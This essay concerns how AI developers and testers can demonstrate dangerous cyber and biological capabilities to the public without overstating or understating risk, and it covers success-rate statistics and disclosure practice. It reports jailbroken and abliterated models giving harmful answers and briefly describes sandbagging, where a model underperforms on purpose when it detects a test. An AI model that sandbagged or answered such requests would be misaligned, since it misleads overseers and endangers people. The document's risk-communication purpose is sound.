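# Demonstrating dangerous AI capabilities in public without distorting perceived risk

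## What a capability demonstration is and how it can mislead

A capability demonstration shows a public or semi-public audience what an AI model can do, through a live session, a recording, a transcript or a report of test results. The demonstrations that cause the most argument concern dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping with a biological weapon, which could cause serious harm if someone misused the model or lost control of it. AI developers, government testing bodies, universities and campaigning nonprofits all give such demonstrations, usually to people who cannot run the tests themselves.

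A model's skill can be impressive without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but the reader still has no centrifuges or fissile material. People watching a demonstration see the skill but have to guess at the constraints on using it to cause harm.

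Developers also add safeguards to their models, including training to refuse harmful requests, filters, and monitoring. Testers often disable these to find out what the underlying model can do. Results with safeguards off and on measure different things, and an audience that confuses them will badly misjudge the risk.

### The forms a demonstration takes

A test report usually gives an audience the most information. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated company network that experts build for a model to attack. The two OpenAI models broke into the range without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in. The institute, a government body, stated alongside the result that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the result does not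 reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

Recording a demonstration makes it easier to watch, but also easier to shape. In July 2025 a member of Anthropic's testing team showed House members a video of a simulated attack on a replica of the network of Equifax, the credit bureau that hackers breached in 2017. According to Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary of the session, the presenter said that the video ran faster than real time and that the actual attack took "well under an hour". He also said that the company's Claude model could not do this "out of the box" and needed a toolkit that had taken researchers a good deal of work. Without those remarks, viewers could have concluded that Claude was able to carry out the attack without the toolkit, and faster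 than it actually did.

Redacted transcripts reach the public mostly through the press. For The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations about pathogens and toxins. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, asked the paper not to name the pathogen for fear of inspiring an attack. Redaction limits what a reader can learn from a transcript, and so does selection, because a reader with a single chosen transcript cannot tell whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. Volkov (2025) writes in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* that researchers commonly publish transcripts of selected runs only. His group, which builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public, logs every model call with an outside provider so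 that nobody can alter the record later.

In a live demonstration, the audience can sometimes type the prompts. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, set up laptops in a House hearing room that September. The laptops ran "abliterated" models, which are chatbots with the refusal mechanism removed. One congressional staffer asked how to plan a terrorist attack, got a step-by-step answer, and then typed "Should I do this?" The model replied yes. "Seeing is believing", said Pedro Allende, the under secretary for science and technology, who thought the experience of typing such a question was irreplaceable for a member of Congress. The exchange showed the staffer that the model would answer, but it could not show whether the plan would have worked.

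Closed briefings are often live sessions too, but outsiders learn about them second-hand and hear the reactions without seeing the evidence. When Anthropic executives showed the House Homeland Security Committee their model Mythos in May 2026, GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) had to rely on two anonymous people for its account. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reported that the organisers of a closed NCITE session the month before concealed which models they were using. Lawmakers described the models' answers to journalists on the way out.

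The simplest capability demonstration is an announcement that someone has found something. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and described the findings as no immediate threat to the public.

Presenters mix these forms. MIT AI Alignment, preparing an exhibit for Congress on AI-generated phone calls, planned to play recordings and, where feasible, place a live call. CivAI, a nonprofit that builds demonstrations, shows some to chosen audiences and offers other versions to the public. *How Far Will AI Go?*, its public page, lets visitors generate instructions on topics chosen to be unethical but not meaningfully dangerous, such as hiding an affair with a coworker. This is a softened demonstration, meaning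 that it shows less than its maker knows. Presenters can also soften a demonstration by redacting parts of it, using a weaker model, keeping safeguards active or choosing mild wording.

### The example model

Suppose a developer has tested a model, which we'll call the example model, against a simulated company network under three sets of conditions.

| Conditions | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
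| Safeguards off, no active defenders | 6 of 10 runs |
| Safeguards off, active defenders | 1 of 10 runs |
| Safeguards on | 0 of 20 runs |

All three results are true, and a newspaper could build three quite different stories on them.

Something similar happened with Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, but nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the model some of its access in advance. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the time of the fastest run, though the summary line does mention that the safeguards were off. Such tests commonly have no security team. The AI Security Institute wrote that its ranges lacked, among other things, active defenders, defensive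 tooling and penalties for setting off alerts.

### From capability to risk

A demonstration establishes that something can happen. Risk also depends on who would try it, how often they would succeed, what defences they would meet and how bad the result would be. For break-ins by the example model, a crude version is a product:

expected harm per year = attempts × success rate without defenders × share of successes that defenders fail to stop × harm per break-in

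Say that attackers who have got round the safeguards make 200 attempts a year, that every target has active defenders, and that a break-in costs $3 million. The tests give a success rate of 0.6 without defenders. With defenders it falls to 0.1, so the defenders fail to stop one success in six. Then:

200 × 0.6 × 1/6 × $3 million = $60 million

That is 20 break-ins a year. If the same attackers would have managed 8 with the tools they already have, the model accounts for the other 12, or $36 million. Researchers call this difference uplift, and a demonstration without a comparison group cannot measure it.

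The number of attempts depends on how many people could carry out a dangerous activity and what share of them want to. CivAI puts the number who could at 30,000 in 2022, 200,000 with present AI and 1.5 million in 2028. *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats* (Gross, 2025) reports the same figures as CivAI's estimates for recreating a virus like polio. CivAI then assumes that 0.001 per cent of these people would do it, which gives 2 people now and 15 in 2028. The method is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. The willing share is a guess, and a tenfold error in it changes the answer tenfold. The calculation also doesn't account for failure or defences.

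CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. A demonstration based on the first result would be accurate but would omit the laboratory work, where most novices fail. The risk also depends on the actor. A state laboratory or a trained insider already has the equipment and skill, so a better protocol may remove the last obstacle. Where the possible harm is very large, as with a pandemic agent, even a small probability can mean a large expected harm.

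The factors can also change at different times. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, months after Mythos had shown what it could do, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Widely available hacking software and cheap models let them attack faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost. A demonstration of one brilliant break-in would not have led anyone to expect this rise in ordinary attacks.

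### Two directions of distortion

Perceived risk is how likely and how severe an audience believes a harm to be. It is calibrated when it matches the best available evidence, and distorted when it is higher or lower than that evidence supports. Someone who hears only that the example model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs will not account for defenders and will estimate the harm at $360 million a year, six times too high. Someone who hears only about the 20 failures with safeguards on may estimate it near zero, which is too low if attackers can get around the safeguards or find a similar model without them. NCITE counts more than 5,000 abliterated models (models modified to remove refusals) that are free to download.

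A single demonstration can correct an underestimate of one risk while creating an overestimate of another. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app in which CivAI had gotten older models from Google and Anthropic to give what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. CivAI showed it privately to about two dozen offices. Senior congressional staff at one of them were shocked, because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented this. The demonstration corrected that belief, but it could easily lead viewers to overestimate a novice's ability to produce the virus. The reporter, who was not a biologist, could not tell whether the recipes would work. CivAI said that outside experts had found the steps "by and large correct", while Anthropic's own trials had placed its model below the company's threshold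 for danger. These findings can both be true, because a novice with correct instructions may still lack the laboratory skill to carry them out.

The encryption announcements of December 2026 made the risk easy both to overestimate and to underestimate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the sequence. On Monday, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the era of quantum computers, and independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of the move to newer encryption. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was, cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an official had to tell people that they didn't need to hoard food. By Saturday, a member of the public could have believed both that bank accounts were in danger that week,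 which overstated the risk, and that the reassurances made the upgrade optional, which understated it. The price fall is weak evidence of panic, though, because an investor who hadn't been told which algorithm was affected might reasonably sell.

### Audiences and aims

People can respond to a demonstration in different ways depending on who they are. Members of the public can change their own habits, move their money, and put pressure on companies and politicians, but most cannot secure a network. Lawmakers can write laws and budgets, and their conclusions seem to depend on what the presenters choose to show. After the Mythos briefing, a committee aide spoke of getting the best American models to federal defenders before adversaries could exploit the flaws. After the session on jailbroken models, members of the same committee talked about missing guardrails and how easily the wrong person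 could obtain the tools.

People who defend systems can act most directly, and they need to know which systems are at risk, from which weaknesses, and how soon. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed them on the day of the Zero Energy report, telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Defenders can sometimes act on much less detail. The joint statement on cryptography named no broken algorithm, but it said which standards remained sound, which is enough to start a migration. Anything public also reaches possible attackers. They can copy a method or simply learn that a line of attack is worth trying, so even a bare announcement is an information hazard, a true statement that can help someone do harm.

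Presenters may want to inform, to persuade, or to avoid helping attackers, and most want some of each. In Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, CivAI's founders say they pitch no particular policy and offer a "foundational education". The Center for AI Policy says openly in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* that it wants its exhibition to motivate Congress to legislate. Informing and persuading are hard to separate in practice, and TIME covered CivAI's Washington tour as "a new lobbying tool".

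Informing people conflicts with persuading them when part of the truth is more persuasive than the whole. A campaigner for regulation would cite the example model's 6 of 10, a salesman would cite its 0 of 20, and neither would have to lie. Developers are tempted to cite either result, because a frightening one also advertises a powerful product. People have long been tempted to depict threats strongly to get others to act, and psychologists study such messages as fear appeals.

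Informing the public also conflicts with withholding information from attackers, because the details an expert needs to check a claim are often the ones an attacker needs. In CivAI's private app, these included DNA sequences to order and catalogue numbers for laboratory tools. Google said it could not verify the work without reviewing it. CivAI has called its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand", but interaction shows only whether the model responds. Relman's account is even harder to check, because a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming even the chatbot. Readers know that an expert found the output chilling, and must judge his account on that basis.

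## Establishing what the model can do before showing it

An accurate demonstration requires measuring the model's capability first, and a success rate is only one of the measurements needed. The same model can break into a test network every time or never, depending on how the testers set up the test. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, covers most of what a developer should know before staging a demonstration.

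| Measurement | Question it answers | In the Zero Energy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off and on | How much do the safeguards prevent? | Off only |
| Elicitation | How hard did the testers try to get the best performance? | A goal, and no human help |
| Attempts | How much could luck explain? | 12 runs for each of the two successful models |
| Cost | Who could afford it? | Median of $168 for the newer model, $429 for the older |
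| Comparison with people and existing tools | What does the model add? | An older model, but no human attackers |
| Defenders | Would it work against people who respond? | Automated protection, no security team |

### The Zero Energy tests

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak route for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and Thesis9 explains that an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the older one.

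Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several smaller conditions besides the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the head start from a setup mistake. The testers had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which didn't work well in a simulated network, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Thesis9 notes that the small size gives a model fewer ways in but also less to search through.

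A headline that kept the main conditions would be clumsy: "AI model breaks into simulated company network in all 12 runs, with safeguards off, no defenders and a head start". If an editor cuts "safeguards off", readers will think anyone with a subscription can do this. Cutting "no defenders" suggests the model got past a security team. Cutting "a head start" suggests it got in from outside, whereas the institute says the models effectively began with an attacker's foothold already in place.

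Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) omits all of these conditions. The headline translates roughly as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." It also omits the word "simulated" and names the public product, although Constantin reports that the institute tested a pre-release version. The five hours again come from the fastest run, which cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. Comparing them with the months of construction is also misleading, because nobody timed human attackers on the same network and breaking into a system generally takes less time than building it.

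The head start matters less than it may seem, because real attackers sometimes begin with a foothold someone else gained. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on another model's progress. But the 12 successes don't show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would have got in without the mistake. The institute plans to test the next version of the range both from outside the network and from an existing foothold.

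### Results with and without safeguards

A developer should measure the same tasks with and without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the developer should publish both results. The result without safeguards shows how much harm becomes possible if someone gets around them, retrains the model or steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The result with safeguards shows whether they work, provided the testers try seriously to defeat them.

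If a model gives no dangerous help with safeguards on, it may be unable to help or it may be refusing to. If it is unable, the next, more capable version may be able to help, but if it is refusing, it may start helping sooner, when somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse.

FAR.AI illustrated the argument with four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to set off the safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. The models have long been superseded and the figures are out of date, but the pattern is still useful.

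| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

Measuring only knowledge or only compliance can hide differences in risk between models. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. o1 complied about as rarely as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it knew much more and would have been the greater worry if its safeguards had failed. FAR.AI set arbitrary thresholds of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. FAR.AI called the exercise a proof of concept, which seems right because answering exam questions about chemistry is a long way from making a weapon.

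Developers' reporting was patchy at the time. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results only from "low-refusal" versions of Claude, and Google had published results only from Gemini 1.5 with full safeguards. FAR.AI wanted developers to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance. It also wanted government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, as the AI Security Institute did for Zero Energy.

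More recently, OpenAI reported that in cyber jailbreak tests with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is therefore both better at breaking into networks and harder to misuse, but someone who read only the Zero Energy results wouldn't learn that it is harder to misuse. Repeated tries could still get an answer. If 8.5 per cent of requests get through and each try is independent, someone who makes ten tries has a 59 per cent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice the tries aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky. A break-in also takes much more than one answer.

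A developer might object that publishing results from a model tested without safeguards frightens people about a product they can't get. That is a good reason to print the results with safeguards beside them. The objection is weaker for a model with downloadable weights, since users can remove its refusals and get results close to those without safeguards.

### Why a failed test sets no upper limit

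GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy. The institute left open whether the model could do it, because more time, different prompts or more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) might have been enough. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for efforts to get a model's best performance, such as giving it tools, improving the prompts, training it further on the task and allowing more attempts.

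Let p(s) be the model's success rate in set-up s, where s includes the tools, the prompts, any extra training and the budget. Attackers will look for the set-up that works best, so the capability that matters is the highest p(s) among all the set-ups within their reach. A test measures p(s) for only one set-up. A result of 60 per cent shows that the highest value is at least 60 per cent, but a result of zero doesn't narrow the range, because a success rate can't be below zero.

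For the same reason, successes are lower bounds on what a model can do. The institute called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could all have improved them.

The choice of tools can matter as much as the choice of model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's ranking of models by hacking ability, warns that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use it with tools and controlling software. The Next Web covered the report under the headline *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, but cautions that nobody has independently verified one of the report's figures, which supports what the firm sells. The point also holds outside Booz Allen's report, since Claude needed a specially built toolkit in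 the Equifax simulation that Anthropic showed to House members, and would have failed a test without it.

A model may also do badly on purpose if it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators call this sandbagging, and better tools won't correct it.

A model's failures can be good evidence that it is safe, even though they don't set a limit on what it can do, so critics can't dismiss every reassuring result. The strength of the evidence depends on what the testers tried. They can raise the budget in steps and report whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped. If a tenfold increase in the budget made no difference, another tenfold increase is less likely to. They can also run a second model in the same set-up. The Astra models' success showed that Zero Energy was solvable, so Sol's failures there are more informative than failures on a range that no model had solved.

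How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. A developer could fairly imitate a petty criminal with a few hundred dollars and publicly available tools, but a state's hacking unit could spend months building better software. A developer that says its model "cannot" do something should say which attacker it imitated.

### How much ten runs can show

Even with a fixed set-up, a model that succeeds on one run may fail on the next, so the result of a short test depends partly on luck. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true success rate in about 95 per cent of repeated tests.

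For the example model's 6 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10 this becomes (0.792 ± 0.359)/1.384, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The model may fail most of the time, or it may succeed on more than four runs in five.

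The model succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts against active defenders, so the confidence interval for its success rate is about 2 to 40 per cent. Over that interval, the earlier estimate of $60 million a year in expected harm ranges from about $11 million to $240 million, before allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

With safeguards on, the example model failed in all 20 runs. To see how high its true success rate could still be, suppose that the rate is p. The chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, and this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.14. A true rate of up to about 14 per cent is therefore still reasonably compatible with the result. (The Wilson formula gives about 16 per cent, because it divides the 5 per cent between the two ends of the range.)

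Rare successes are especially easy to miss. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of failing every run of a 20-run test. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts with it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 runs without a success. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, that would cost roughly $50,000, which is affordable for a large developer.

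Real tests are often this small. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos solved one of the institute's earlier ranges in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the previous version. This doubling could be chance, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45 per cent would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also solved an industrial range that no model had solved before, which is better evidence of progress than the doubling.

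The Zero Energy result is much less open to this doubt. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win 12 times out of 12 only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate in those conditions is probably above 78 per cent.

Publishing intervals is normal practice for some official testers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model, includes a chart of success rates with 95 per cent intervals. Such intervals account only for chance variation within one set-up, not for errors introduced when testers forget a useful tool or leave out the defenders.

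### Why a passed test need not mean danger

A model can pass a test reliably and still be less dangerous than the result suggests. The test may differ from real targets, and people may already be able to do the same thing without the model.

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the choice of test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It scored 39 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. One likely reason for the gap is that models pick up information about older flaws in training. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar problems, but the higher one may be more relevant to an organisation that is slow to install updates, since the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks involved no new weaknesses.

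Two tests of the same model can seem to disagree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, but reported no success against "fully hardened targets". The AI Security Institute saw the model break into Zero Energy, a network that it too regarded as hardened. The two groups may have had different standards, and the Zero Energy test involved the extra access and the missing Windows protection. The word "hardened" matters because OpenAI uses it in its own danger threshold. One way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The institute says its results support that rating. A presenter who cites the rating should also describe the target, since a lay audience can't know what "hardened" covers.

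The presence of defenders is another large difference. On Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent at finding and exploiting weaknesses, against 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion they scored 52 and 51 per cent. Progress at breaking in may therefore be a poor guide to progress at staying unnoticed, and Zero Energy had no defenders to notice an intrusion. RAND recommends that evaluators move beyond passive systems and hacking competitions and include active defenders. The example model's drop from 6 successes in 10 to 1 in 10 shows how much defenders could affect the result, although real defenders vary more than any test can represent.

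Defenders also raise the average cost of a break-in. If each run of the example model costs $200, one success costs an average of $333 without defenders ($200 divided by 0.6) and $2,000 with them. Each failed attempt against defenders may also alert the target. Both sums are small for an organised criminal group, so the risk of alerting the target may deter it more than the cost.

The comparison with people is often the weakest part of the evidence. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports the institute's caution that the hardest tasks in its trend analysis had limited human comparison data. The institute's Zero Energy tests also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A developer could measure this by giving novices the model and a time limit, giving similar novices only existing tools, and having professionals attempt the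 same network. If professionals with ordinary tools got in on 9 of 10 attempts, the example model's 6 of 10 would add little to what experts can already do. The model's result could still be alarming if novices without it had never got in.

### Stating the uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty may reduce an audience's trust less than developers might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when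 the uncertainty was expressed in words.

That is encouraging for a developer that wants to print "31 to 83 per cent". But the experiments used fairly dry statistics, and a company describing the dangers of its own product may start with less trust. The experiments also measured trust, not whether people understood the risk accurately.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives probability terms fixed meanings in its climate reports, so that "very likely" means at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences with these terms conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the term, the answers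 moved closer to the IPCC's definitions, and people distinguished better between the terms.

If audiences read AI claims the same way, calling a break-in "very unlikely" will make it sound more probable than the developer means, and calling it "very likely" will make it sound less probable. The common phrase "the model could break into a company network" is worse, because it's true of a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and of one that never fails. Counts such as "6 of 10" avoid this and also show how small the test was. The developer can question a particular audience to check whether it understands the counts.

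For the example model, a claim that keeps its conditions might be:

> With safeguards off, the model broke into a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs when the network was undefended, and in 1 of 10 when defenders were active. With safeguards on, it failed in all 20 runs. Because we ran so few tests, the true success rates could plausibly be 31 to 83 per cent without defenders, 2 to 40 per cent with them, and up to 14 per cent with safeguards on. Better tools could raise all three rates. We have not tested the model on a real network or compared it with human attackers.

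A presenter with time for only one sentence could say that the model "broke into a test network in 6 of 10 tries with its safeguards off and nobody defending, and in none of 20 tries with its safeguards on". This omits the intervals and the result against defenders, but it includes the two conditions that an audience is most likely to get wrong.

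## Deciding what to publish, what to share privately and what to withhold

A developer that has carefully measured a dangerous capability still has to decide how much of the evidence to release. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. Suppose the example model got into the simulated network through a previously unknown flaw in a remote-login program that thousands of real companies use. Those companies could learn what to fix from a full log of the break-in, but criminals could also use it to learn how to get in.

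### How true information can do harm

Such a log would be an information hazard, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011). In his terms, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb, which can give someone a project to pursue even without the details needed to carry it out.

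An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Attackers have many more possible methods than they have time to investigate, so experts who warn about one can show them where to look. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that he and his associates had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make.

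Attention hazards are hard to avoid in capability demonstrations, which exist to attract attention, and redaction doesn't remove them. How much the attention helps attackers depends on what they have already heard. After years of news about AI and hacking, criminals would learn almost nothing from the statement "AI can break into networks", but "Our model got in through a remote-login program" would lead some of them to examine remote-login programs.

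### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing a finding prevents more misuse than it causes. Attackers gain from a publication only if they wouldn't otherwise have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers. They must also notice the publication, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires.

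The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to use the finding but not skilled enough to have made it. The paper calls this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". A state's hacking unit may already know about the flaw in the remote-login program, and a novice may not be able to follow a technical description of it. A competent criminal gang could gain a great deal from that description. If the developer also published working attack code, the novice could exploit the flaw too.

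How much defenders gain from publication depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects people less.

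Publishing biological knowledge often helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. An attacker with a published recipe and a suitable laboratory might need less time. Publication can still favour defenders when an effective treatment exists or can be developed quickly.

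Some flaws have a known fix that is slow and expensive to apply. In 2003 a computer scientist showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he was following the customs of computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a quick fix.

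The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It argues that this is because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's trust in a familiar voice. Detection tools are of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade any detector they can obtain.

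This argument rests on reasoning and examples, not a count of actual harms, and it dates from a time when AI's likely misuses were fake text and fake voices. Hacking demonstrations mostly involve software, which can be patched. But the log of an AI break-in reveals both the flaw in the program and the tools and prompts that enabled the model to find it. Once patched, the flaw is nearly worthless to attackers, but they may still be able to use the tools and prompts to find new ones. A developer could therefore publish the flaw after it is patched and keep the tools and prompts private for much longer.

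Researchers often defend publication by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could use the same excuse. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right when developers can still coordinate, but less so when a rival is about to publish regardless.

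### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a customary procedure for dual-use information, known as coordinated disclosure or responsible disclosure. For the flaw in the remote-login program it would go as follows:

1. The developer confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the program's maker, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it.
2. The maker gets a limited time to write, test and distribute a patch, and the developer keeps quiet in the meantime. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long allowed 90 days.
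3. The developer publishes the flaw once the patch is out or the deadline has passed. It may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks so that users have time to update.

The deadline exists because a maker that faced no publicity might never fix the flaw. The extra weeks are useful because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch changed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

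The procedure depends on having someone to report to. If a model can help with a pathogen, no single company can issue a patch, although the developer could privately warn governments and the firms that make DNA to order, which can screen suspicious requests. The developer can also strengthen its own safeguards, but that doesn't affect other models with the same ability.

The right amount to disclose can vary with the danger. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe both openly at little risk.

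The theoretical attack that Anthropic published on 30 November was on some forms of lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that this time the company showed the result to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publication. Because the work was public, cryptographers could check for themselves that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer and was therefore impractical. They had no chance to check the findings that caused alarm later that week.

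### Four levels of detail

A developer can choose among several levels of disclosure between silence and full publication, and can give different levels to different people.

| Level | What the developer of the example model would release | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| That it happened | "Our model broke into a simulated company network" | Anyone |
| Success rates and conditions | 6 of 10 runs undefended, 1 of 10 defended, 0 of 20 with safeguards on | Anyone, in most cases |
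| Redacted recording | A run with the program's name and the commands hidden | Lawmakers and journalists, then the public if specialists can't recover the hidden parts |
| Full method | The flaw, complete logs, tools and prompts | The program's maker and government testers, each getting the parts they need |

Announcing a capability without details gives attackers the least help, but the audience must then guess how often the model succeeded and under what conditions. Publishing the success rates and conditions usually helps attackers very little more and corrects the worst of those guesses, so a developer willing to announce a capability should normally publish these too. In some cases, though, a precise list of conditions could identify the vulnerable program, or a very low cost per run could persuade criminals that the attack is worth trying.

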